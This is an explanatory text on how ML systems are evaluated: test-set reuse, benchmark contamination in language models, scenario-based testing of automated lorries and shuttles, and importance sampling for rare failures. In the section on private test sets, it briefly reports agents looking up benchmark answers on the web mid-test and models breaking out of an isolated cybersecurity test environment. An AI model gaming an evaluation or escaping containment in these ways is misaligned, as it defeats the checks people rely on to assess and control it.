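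Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants saw their scores on one part of the test set during the competition, and their scores on a hidden part decided the winner. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, the two scores agreed well, and among the best entries the differences attributable to reusing the test data were typically below one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had test sets that were very small or whose two parts were not random samples of the same data. One had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but from only seven people. For competitions scored by accuracy, the researchers suggest at least 10,000 test cases.

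Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the most direct experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and chose settings such as the learning rate on either a validation set or the test set. Choosing on the test set raised reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small data set of paraphrased sentences. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Each search tried only 30 randomly chosen settings, so the experiment does not show the effect of years of deliberate tuning.

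Deliberately tuning a model to a test set can inflate its score on that set. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle physics competition in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team placed first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one.

Mania and colleagues attribute the limited harm from test-set reuse partly to the similarity of the models. On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. A thousand similar models provide far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones. They also mention a theoretical argument that reuse does less harm if developers check only whether a new model beats the previous best and ignore the models that do not, and they cite evidence that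 test sets with many possible answers are harder to overfit. A pedestrian detector that answers only yes or no would get less of this last protection.

These findings are more reassuring when test results are used to rank models than when they are used to argue that a system is safe. A shift of 0.1 percentage points is negligible when models are wrong on 5% of images, but it is as large as the bus detector's entire miss rate.

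### Benchmark contamination in language models

Language models learn from so much text that developers struggle to keep test items out of it, a problem called benchmark contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: developers collect the benchmark's files from the web, blog posts and teaching materials discuss its questions, practice questions used in later training include similar items, or somebody adds the items deliberately to raise the score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories and forums, which shortens their useful life. The bus developer may face the same problem if the detector starts from a model that another company trained on web images.

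When the training data are public, researchers can search them for passages that match test items, although this misses reworded items. Otherwise they examine the model, for example by checking whether it assigns the items unusually high probability, can complete a question from its first half, or does worse on newly written equivalents. The results of these checks are often ambiguous.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much test material standard filters leave in training data. They searched all of the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of its initial training text. They found items equivalent in content to 76% of the competitive programming problems in CodeForces and to every one of the simpler problems in MBPP. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.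 When the researchers trained models on reworded items at a realistic rate of about four in 10,000, accuracy on other items from the same reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points.

The most blatant recent case is in Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. The researchers gave four base models, which have had only their initial training, a few solved examples and a test question, and let them continue writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test items word for word, including 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval with the reference solutions and even a spelling mistake. Counting every reproduced item as wrong cut its average score on 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four. The adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. However, a model that reproduces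 no test items may still have been trained on them.

Finding a test item in the training data does not show how much its presence raised the score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect by experiment. Each task had four possible answers, and only a private list determined which was right. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by almost as much when Singh reworded the tasks. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, so lighter exposure may have a smaller effect.

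### Private and renewed test sets

Two common remedies are to keep the test items secret and to replace them regularly. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways a model can get an undeserved score, and argue that a private test set prevents only one of them.

| How the score becomes inflated | Private test set | Regularly renewed test set |
|---|---|---|
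| The items are in the training data | Prevents it while the items stay secret | Prevents it until the new items spread |
| The documents behind the items are in the training data | No help | Helps if the documents are new too |
| The training data reveal how a predicted event turned out | No help | Helps if the event happened after training |
| The items follow a pattern that the model has practised | No help | Little help if new items follow the old pattern |
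| The model finds the answers during the test | Little help if it can reach them | Little help if it can reach them |

The last row matters for agents (models that can use tools). Angulo and colleagues cite 2025 research in which agents found a benchmark and its answers on the web during the test. Cutting off the network usually prevents this, but in July 2026 models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment.

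Keeping test data secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the labels, and a developer who receives a score after every attempt can still tune a model to the test set without seeing it. A competition organiser can limit such tuning with the method in *The Ladder* (2015), which publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the entrant's previous best. On 1,785 Kaggle submissions, the method produced rankings very close to the originals.

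The bus operator can easily renew the test data by filming new drives after the detector is finished. The detector cannot have been trained on encounters that had not yet happened. The new drives still have to represent the conditions of use, and the new score may differ from the old one simply because the encounters were harder.

### Records of data origin and test-set access

An assessor cannot judge independence from the score alone. Angulo and colleagues had outside coders examine 38 documents that reported test results for AI models. Only 5% fully described how the testers had kept test items out of training, and none addressed all five problems. Their proposed disclosure form accepts "unknown" as an answer, with a reason, because a tester often cannot inspect another company's training data. For the bus detector, the record should contain:

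- the date, street, drive and camera for every recording, and the rule that divided the recordings between training and test
- the results of a search for duplicates, including reworded or slightly altered ones where the data are text
- the origin of any model or data from outside, with "unknown" where the supplier will not say
- every run on the test set, including failed candidates, with the version tested, who saw the result and what they changed afterwards
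- for a model with tools, what it could reach during the test and a log of what it did

The assessor can check the log of test runs to see how many candidates the developer tried and whether earlier results influenced later ones. If the developer fixed 1,000 candidates in advance, the assessor can use the limit of 0.22% instead of 0.145%, provided the encounters are independent. If the log is missing, the operator should film new drives and test the final detector on them once.

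## Testing by scenario

New drives give the operator independent test data, but almost all of it is uneventful driving. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations. A scenario describes a course of events, with parameters such as speed and distance. A simulator can run thousands of dangerous scenarios that a vehicle might take years to encounter on the road. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed the approach because validating highly automated vehicles by distance driven would cost too much.

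### From a description to a test

Consider again the self-driving lorry on a freeway that Dietterich uses as an example, and a car that cuts in ahead of it. Engineers would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the operational design domain into scenarios, such as cut-ins, traffic jams and roadworks.
2. Describe each scenario in words.
3. Give its parameters ranges and, if possible, probability distributions.
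4. Choose concrete cases, with one value for each parameter.
5. Run them in simulation, on a test track or on the road.
6. Judge each run against pass criteria.

Menzel and colleagues named the three levels of description that result from steps 2 to 4. With invented numbers, the cut-in looks like this:

| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A slower car moves from the left lane into the lorry's lane, just ahead of it |
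| Logical scenario | Lorry's speed 60 to 90 km/h, gap 5 to 50 m, car 0 to 40 km/h slower, lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds |
| Concrete scenario | Lorry's speed 80 km/h, gap 20 m, car 18 km/h slower, lane change lasting 3 seconds |

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) traces the scheme to the German research project PEGASUS and lists a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between the functional and logical levels.

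A concrete scenario does not state what the lorry should do, so Menzel and colleagues require engineers to add the expected behaviour before using the scenario as a test case. "No collision" is a reasonable criterion for the case in the table. The lorry closes the gap at 5 metres a second, so with a reaction time of one second it has 15 metres left and can avoid the car by braking at about 0.8 m/s². If the gap were 8 metres and the car were 36 km/h slower than the lorry, they would touch after 0.8 seconds, before the lorry had begun to brake. The lorry could pass the test only by acting earlier. Dietterich suggests, among other measures, that it slow down whenever another vehicle overtakes it.

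### Sources of scenarios

Experts derive some scenarios from a hazard analysis. They agree on a vocabulary of roads, vehicles and manoeuvres, drawn partly from traffic law and road-building standards, and combine the terms systematically. The combinations can include situations that nobody has recorded, but only ones the vocabulary can describe.

Crash reports are a second source of scenarios. They show how situations became dangerous for human drivers, who get tired and distracted. The reports may omit situations that confuse only a neural network.

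Recordings of ordinary traffic show which scenarios occur and how often. Neither a hazard analysis nor a collection of crash reports can show how often by itself. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), for example, presents concrete scenarios extracted from recordings of German motorways to match a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. However, traffic recordings contain few dangerous events.

### ISO 21448 and ISO 34502

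A lorry can hit the car that cuts in even though every part works as designed, for instance because its software was never good at judging the speed of a car seen from the side. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards of this kind. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four areas:

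| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cut-in 40 m ahead | A cut-in 8 m ahead by a much slower car |
| Unknown | Unforeseen, but the lorry would cope | Unforeseen, and the lorry would not cope |

According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers have to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. Tests from a catalogue of scenarios address only the first claim. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) criticize ISO 21448 for requiring data sets to approximate the real world well without giving practical guidance on how to collect them.

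ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), or ISO 34502, adds a process for evaluating safety by scenario during product development. According to BSI's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the human-machine interface. That scope includes the lorry but not the shuttle buses in city streets.

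### What a pass supports

If the lorry passes the concrete test with a 20-metre gap, the engineers know that this version of the software handled that case on that run. Even a repeat may turn out differently. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers drove a full-size car towards a pedestrian dummy on a test track. In five runs of one test case, the car's closest distance to the dummy ranged from about 3 to 14 metres.

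To extend a pass to the scenario's whole range, engineers need a further argument. One option is to argue from smoothness. Let $g(x)$ be the closest distance between the vehicles when the parameters have the values $x$, and suppose that

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some known constant $L$. A test at $x_0$ then rules out a collision at every point closer to $x_0$ than $g(x_0)/L$. If the lorry stays 6 metres away in the 20-metre test, and each metre of initial gap changes the closest distance by at most 2 metres, the pass covers all gaps between 17 and 23 metres, provided the other parameters stay the same.

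$L$ is usually unknown for a system with learned components, and it may have no useful value. For example, a detector might find the car at 20 metres and miss it at 20.1. In the pedestrian experiment, 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases gave unsafe results, and the researchers found no simple relation between those results and the parameters.

Engineers can instead draw cut-ins at random from the scenario's distribution. If the lorry passes all of 3,000 cut-ins drawn this way, the failure-free bound gives 95% confidence that it fails in at most one cut-in in 1,000. This bound applies only to the assumed distribution and, if the tests were simulated, to the simulator. Passing 3,000 cases on an evenly spaced grid does not support the same claim, because a grid contains as many 5-metre gaps as 40-metre ones, however often each occurs on the road.

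Coverage figures can make a set of tests look more thorough than it is. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage of five parameters after just over 1,000 runs, meaning every range of every parameter occurred at least once. The parameters had 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 ranges, which makes 15,120 combinations, and those runs could include at most 7% of them.

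### Agreement between simulation and reality

Most scenario tests take place in simulation because track tests are slow. In the pedestrian experiment, about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day to complete around 25 runs. Simulated tests miss failures if their conditions are easier than real ones, and produce failures that would not happen in reality if the conditions are harder.

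Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, observed both errors in indoor tests of a small model car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. They ran the same courses in reality, in simulation and in mixed reality, where a real car drives while software draws virtual objects into its sensor data. One driving system steered directly from camera images, while the other had separate modules for planning, control and detecting obstacles with a depth sensor. The table shows the share of runs that failed in the three comparisons where simulation and reality disagreed.

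| Driving system and course | Reality | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Both systems passed every run of an easier course in all settings, and the modular system also passed every run in the unfamiliar room. To find out why the modular system failed on the difficult course, the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions. It then passed all eight real runs, so the failures came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The experiment was small and used a model car rather than a full-size vehicle, but the result should worry anyone who tests a learned detector on clean simulated images.

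The full-size car gave a more favourable result. The researchers took seven simulated cases to the track. They ran the cases that had failed in simulation eight times, and five of those runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed, 14 were safe. In the other, the car's centre came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Simulation was therefore good at finding dangerous cases, but the researchers considered it too inaccurate to guarantee anything about the real car.

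Evidence of this sort is scarce. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Realistic images are useful, but a safety argument needs evidence that tests have the same pass/fail results in simulation as on the road.

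### Collecting training data by scenario

Dietterich wants developers to use scenarios before testing begins, when they collect the training data. Instead of gathering whatever data exist, they would deliberately seek examples of every case, including the corner cases. His procedure starts with a real-world sample, a first version of the component, and a simulator that the developers have checked against reality. They then repeat a cycle:

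1. Fit a surrogate model, a cheap statistical model that predicts how the component will do in untried cases and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Use it to choose a batch of new cases, for example cut-ins at gaps where the prediction is very uncertain.
3. Generate training examples of these cases in simulation.
4. Retrain the component and update the surrogate model.

Developers stop collecting data when the data cover the possible situations reasonably well and the hazardous ones thoroughly. They can also check the network's output at points between two neighbouring training examples. If the output at a point is far from a straight line between the outputs for the two examples, they collect a new example there. Dietterich warns that the methods for finding such points may not scale to large networks.

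One example of this approach is AdvSim, a program that alters the movements of other vehicles to cause as much trouble as possible. The altered scenarios increased collisions by 376%. Retraining on the original data plus the altered scenarios reduced the collision rate to 17.7%. That is still high, but the scenarios were designed to cause collisions, and the rate in normal driving would be much lower. Because such data over-represent danger, developers cannot use them directly to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. Developers also need fresh cases for the final test.

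### From scenarios to a risk figure

To estimate the overall risk, engineers can use the earlier risk formula with scenarios as the cases, and add a term for all the scenarios missing from the catalogue:

$$R = \sum_{j} \lambda_j\, p_j\, s_j \;+\; \lambda_0\, p_0\, s_0$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is how often scenario $j$ occurs, $p_j$ is the probability that the vehicle fails in it, and $s_j$ is the severity.

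Suppose the lorry's catalogue contains only two scenarios, with these invented figures for 100 million hours of driving:

| | Ordinary cut-in | Cut-in followed by hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Failure probability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Collisions | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths per collision | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Deaths | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The total is 0.6 deaths per 100 million hours, below the one death that Dietterich gives as an example of a tolerable rate. If hard braking after a cut-in is three times as common as assumed, the total rises to 1.6 and the lorry fails the requirement, although it behaves the same in every test. The same error for the ordinary cut-in would raise the total only to 0.8.

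Such errors are easy to make with rare scenarios. If the engineers estimated the frequency of hard braking from ten occurrences in 100,000 hours of recordings, the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18 occurrences, and using the upper end would bring the total to 1.0. The National Academies therefore propose training components to keep the risk below the tolerable level across a range of scenario frequencies. Allowing for a threefold error here would mean that the lorry could fail in at most one in about 1,700 hard-braking cases. The committee warns that a single model designed for every possible mix of scenarios may be so cautious that it performs poorly.

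Dividing the risk by scenario can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. To show a failure probability of one in 1,000 in the hard-braking scenario, engineers need 3,000 runs without a failure, which a simulator could provide quickly. On the road, the lorry would have to drive about 30 million hours to meet the scenario 3,000 times. Engineers can reduce testing further by sampling the dangerous parameter values more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

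### Scenarios missing from the catalogue

The main objection to scenario-based testing is that a catalogue of scenarios is a sample, consisting largely of what people thought of or happened to record. Passing every test in it gives no direct evidence about scenarios outside it. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that rare situations are hard to anticipate, and none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

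One response is to keep adding scenarios to the catalogue. Some interviewees add them from road data and AI-assisted generators, though one warned that generated scenarios can be unrealistic. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a European project, SUNRISE, that lets users search several scenario databases through one interface. Combining databases helps if they have different gaps, but it helps less if their makers used similar recordings and the same list of manoeuvres.

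A second reply is to measure completeness statistically. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, used a neural network to sort 14,058 three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. They then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenes they needed for 95% confidence that no category was missing.

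| Frequency of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

With 64 categories, the data were sufficient for a frequency of one in 1,000 but not for one in 10,000. With 128 or more, they were insufficient even for one in 1,000, probably because some of the known categories were very rare. The researchers have no reliable way to choose the number of categories, so the same recordings can count as complete or incomplete depending on the number chosen. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of real traffic.

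The bottom row is close to 300,000, the figure from the failure-free bound for one category, so the 95% confidence applies to a single missing category. If there were 100 unknown categories, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, about five would still be missing after 300,000 scenes. That frequency is also a lenient standard for a safety argument, because in continuous driving, an event that occurs in one of every 100,000 three-second scenes happens about every 83 hours.

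A third reply is to limit the damage from unknown scenarios. Sahu and Carlan recommend a monitor that restricts the component's output in situations its test data did not cover, though the monitor needs testing too.

The lorry's operator can also check the catalogue against random recordings, which can include situations nobody thought of. Suppose 300,000 hours of recordings, which 100 lorries could collect in a year by driving 3,000 hours each, contain nothing outside the catalogue. With 95% confidence, unlisted scenarios then occur at most once in 100,000 hours, or 1,000 times in 100 million. The two listed scenarios leave room for 0.4 more deaths. At 0.05 deaths per collision, the lorry could crash in at most eight of those 1,000 unforeseen situations without exceeding that allowance, and the operator has no test results showing that it would meet this limit.

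## Accelerated evaluation of rare failures

Simulated runs are much cheaper than road miles, but measuring a rare failure still takes a great many of them. Suppose the shuttle bus hits a pedestrian in one of every million simulated encounters. If engineers draw $N$ encounters at random from a model of ordinary traffic and count the collisions, the standard error of their estimate, as a share of the true rate $p$, is

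$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

Bringing this down to 10% takes about 100 collisions, and therefore about 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ takes $10^{r+2}$ runs.

The cost depends on the simulator. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours to run a commercial lorry's planning software 2,000 times on a machine rented for $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years of machine time and cost about $1.6 million. A large company could spread the work over thousands of machines and pay for it once, but it could hardly pay for it with every software update.

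### Importance sampling

Engineers can avoid most of these runs by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it, a technique known as importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the biased test. $F(x)$ is 1 if the bus hits somebody and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

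$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x).$$

The last expression is an average over the biased test, so engineers can estimate it from $n$ biased runs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The weight $w$ is the same ratio that corrects a test set for covariate shift, except that here the engineers choose $q$ themselves.

If every collision involves a child running out from behind a parked van, the engineers can make these collisions 100,000 times as common. Collisions then occur in 10% of the biased runs, each with a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate averages 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1\,n)}$, which is 10% when $n$ is 900. These 900 runs, with about 90 collisions, give as precise an estimate as 100 million plain runs.

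An ideal sampler would draw only collisions, each as often as it occurs in traffic relative to the others. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building this sampler would require already knowing $p$, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*.

### A missed failure region

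The estimate is unbiased only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every possible encounter that can end in a collision. Suppose that in five of every million encounters the bus also hits someone because a low sun dazzles the camera, but the engineers set all their biased runs at midday. The true rate is then six in a million. The estimate from the 900 runs is still about one in a million, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2, and further runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Checking the weights would not reveal the error either, because all 90 collisions have the same weight, as they would with an ideal sampler.

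Reaching the second region only rarely is hardly better. If one biased run in 10,000 ends in a low-sun collision, each such collision has a weight of 0.05. There is a 91% chance that 900 runs include none, in which case the estimate stays at about one in a million. If they include one, the estimate jumps to about 57 in a million. The estimate is still right on average, but it is nearly always too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

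Plain random runs don't have this blind spot, so they make a good check. A million of them would be a hundredth as many as the full plain test needs. In those runs, the engineers would expect one collision if their estimate were right and six if the low sun mattered as much as it does here. Treating four or more collisions as a warning would catch the error 85% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm.

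### Samplers that adapt

Engineers seldom know beforehand where a learned system fails, so most methods look for the dangerous cases as they go. In 2018 O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which repeats three steps:

1. Run a batch of simulations.
2. Pick out the most dangerous few, for example the 10% in which the vehicles came closest to colliding.
3. Shift the sampling distribution towards cases like these.

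On a simulated stretch of Californian freeway with five other vehicles, this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The advantage was largest for the rarest events.

Multilevel splitting replaces one small probability with a product of larger ones. To estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure, engineers might first find the tenth of all encounters that come closest to failure, then the closest tenth of those, and so on for six stages. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applies a version of this method to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. It estimates one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that plain sampling would need. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha warn that the kinds of failure the method finds depend on the number of samples and on how freely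 the search moves between different cases.

Neural bridge sampling makes the stages overlap smoothly and uses gradients to find changes that make a case more dangerous. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, compared the three methods using the same number of simulations for each. The table, calculated from the paper's results, gives the typical error of each method's estimate as a share of the true failure rate.

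| Task | True failure rate | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in wind | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |

In the second task, splitting did worse than plain sampling because the failures lay in an awkwardly shaped region. The controller in that task came with a mathematical proof that it would succeed from any starting position at rest, but failures appeared when the researchers gave the car a tiny initial speed. They also compared two learned drivers with nearly identical average scores (903 and 899) in a racing game. One failed catastrophically about 25 times in a million and the other about 9.5.

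Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). They trained a neural network to control the traffic around the car under test. The other vehicles drive normally, but at critical moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability that the network sets. The researchers trained the network only on moments when a crash was near, which meant discarding 99.3% of the data in one experiment. On simulated highways, the method needed roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times fewer tests than plain simulation.

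They then put a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual vehicles. After 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, they had estimated the crash rate to within about 30%. They calculated that plain testing would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively.

For one of their simulated cars, Feng and colleagues compared the method with about 234 million plain runs, and the crash rates agreed. Nobody could make that comparison for the real Lincoln, so its crash rate, estimated from 156 tests, lacks this check. Training the network only on the traffic it was generating led to an underestimate of the crash rate. This was probably an example of the missed-region error, because a network that learns only from crashes it already causes has little chance to discover others.

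### Recent tests at Mcity

The same group has since built a full test procedure at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues reported about 3,500 simulated laps with a newer version of Autoware. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver in Michigan. The laps also exposed faults nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, for example, the car got stuck after replanning its path around an encroaching vehicle, a problem which Autoware's developers then fixed.

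Plain simulation would also have worked with a crash rate that high, since 33,000 miles would contain about 100 crashes. Acceleration matters far more for a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver. The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that the sampler chooses which manoeuvres to make more common by estimating how often they would cause a crash if the car under test drove like a human. Learned software may also crash in situations that people handle easily. The sampler can still produce those situations, because it keeps some of the natural variety of traffic, but its crash estimates don't lead it to make them more common.

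### Upper limits that allow for missed regions

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial systems, has looked for a guarantee that survives an imperfect sampler. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes the procedure in three steps: find the region where failures are likely, sample it heavily, and certify an upper limit on the failure rate. The mathematics is in Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the runs from the suspect region and the rest from ordinary use, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true failure rate is then at most

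$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results.

In one demonstration, a simulated drone left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the new method gave an upper limit of 1.38% on this rate, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. Some failures fell outside the suspect region, but the limit accounts for them because most of the runs came from ordinary use.

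However, a failure rate above 1% is not rare, and the method loses its advantage when failures are rare. Even if no run fails, the last term of the formula remains, and at 95% confidence it stays above one in a million until $n$ exceeds 8.6 million, whatever the value of $\alpha$. By the failure-free bound, three million plain runs without a failure would be enough to support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million.

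A tighter formula could reduce the number of runs required, but not below those three million. All possible encounters can be divided into a million groups, each with a probability of one in a million in ordinary traffic. The probabilities in the biased test also add up to one, so at least one group is no more common there than in traffic. If the bus fails in every encounter in that group and in no others, the engineers need about three million biased runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Importance sampling can therefore justify fewer runs only if the engineers have good reason to believe that the biased test makes the encounters in which the bus fails more common, and the estimate from 900 runs depends entirely on that belief.

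### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Some methods are not designed to estimate a failure rate. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

Adaptive stress testing is a method for the second task. A program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as errors in the reported position of a nearby car, and learns by trial and error to cause a collision. It receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances. If a run ends without a collision, the program is penalized, but less so if the vehicles came close. Over many runs, it learns fairly plausible ways to make the system fail.

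Warner and colleagues tried this on the commercial lorry planner, in a manoeuvre where another vehicle cuts into the lorry's lane. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and uses it to produce new ones.

| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
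| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The 94.6% and 3.1% figures measure how well each search had learned to cause collisions, not the planner's failure rate in traffic, because the planner was the same in all three rows. Only the plain runs give direct evidence of that rate, and they support an upper limit of about one collision in 670 such manoeuvres. This limit holds only for the assumed position errors, which the researchers chose as an upper bound on what a sensor meeting its specification would produce.

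Estimating a failure rate from search results requires a weight for each run, calculated from its probability under both the search and ordinary use. Adaptive stress testing is a poor basis for this because it tends to settle on a single kind of failure, a drawback that motivated *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024). In the lorry tests, the diffusion method found more varied and more probable collisions. Failure counts can also mislead, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises evaluations that count failures without checking for near-copies.

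A search is still very useful to developers, because one plausible collision refutes a claim that the system never fails in that manoeuvre and gives engineers something to fix. The diffusion method found nine collisions. Warner and colleagues classed five as planner failures and the other four as physically unavoidable by the time the lorry could react.

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. Sitorus and colleagues count a system as safe if a finite search finds no failure or if the estimated failure probability is low enough. The first condition is much weaker, because a bad search can also miss failures that exist. Engineers could test the search by planting known faults in the software and recording how many the search finds.

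### The remaining premises

Accelerated evaluation needs far fewer runs than plain simulation, but it depends on three premises, each of which engineers can at least partly check.

| Premise | How to check it | Nearest equivalent for a held-out test set |
|---|---|---|
| The model of traffic has the right frequencies | Compare it with records that nobody used to build it, and repeat the calculation with other plausible frequencies | The test data represent the conditions of use |
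| The simulator gives the same outcomes as reality | Repeat a random selection of passes and failures on a test track | None, if the test data are real recordings |
| The sampler reaches every important failure region | Add plain runs, and use a second sampler with a different design | The test set contains enough rare cases |

As with the lorry's scenarios, an error in the assumed frequencies directly affects the estimate, here through the weights. Small errors also multiply over a sequence of events. If a collision needs 20 successive manoeuvres and the model overstates the probability of each by 10%, it overstates the probability of the whole sequence almost sevenfold. With importance sampling, engineers can try another traffic model without new simulations by using its probabilities to reweight existing runs. This works only if those runs cover the events that the new model makes common.

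At Mcity, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. The researchers had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics, so this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. Comparing the simulation with another city's records would be a stronger check, but records of human traffic cannot show how people behave around driverless vehicles.

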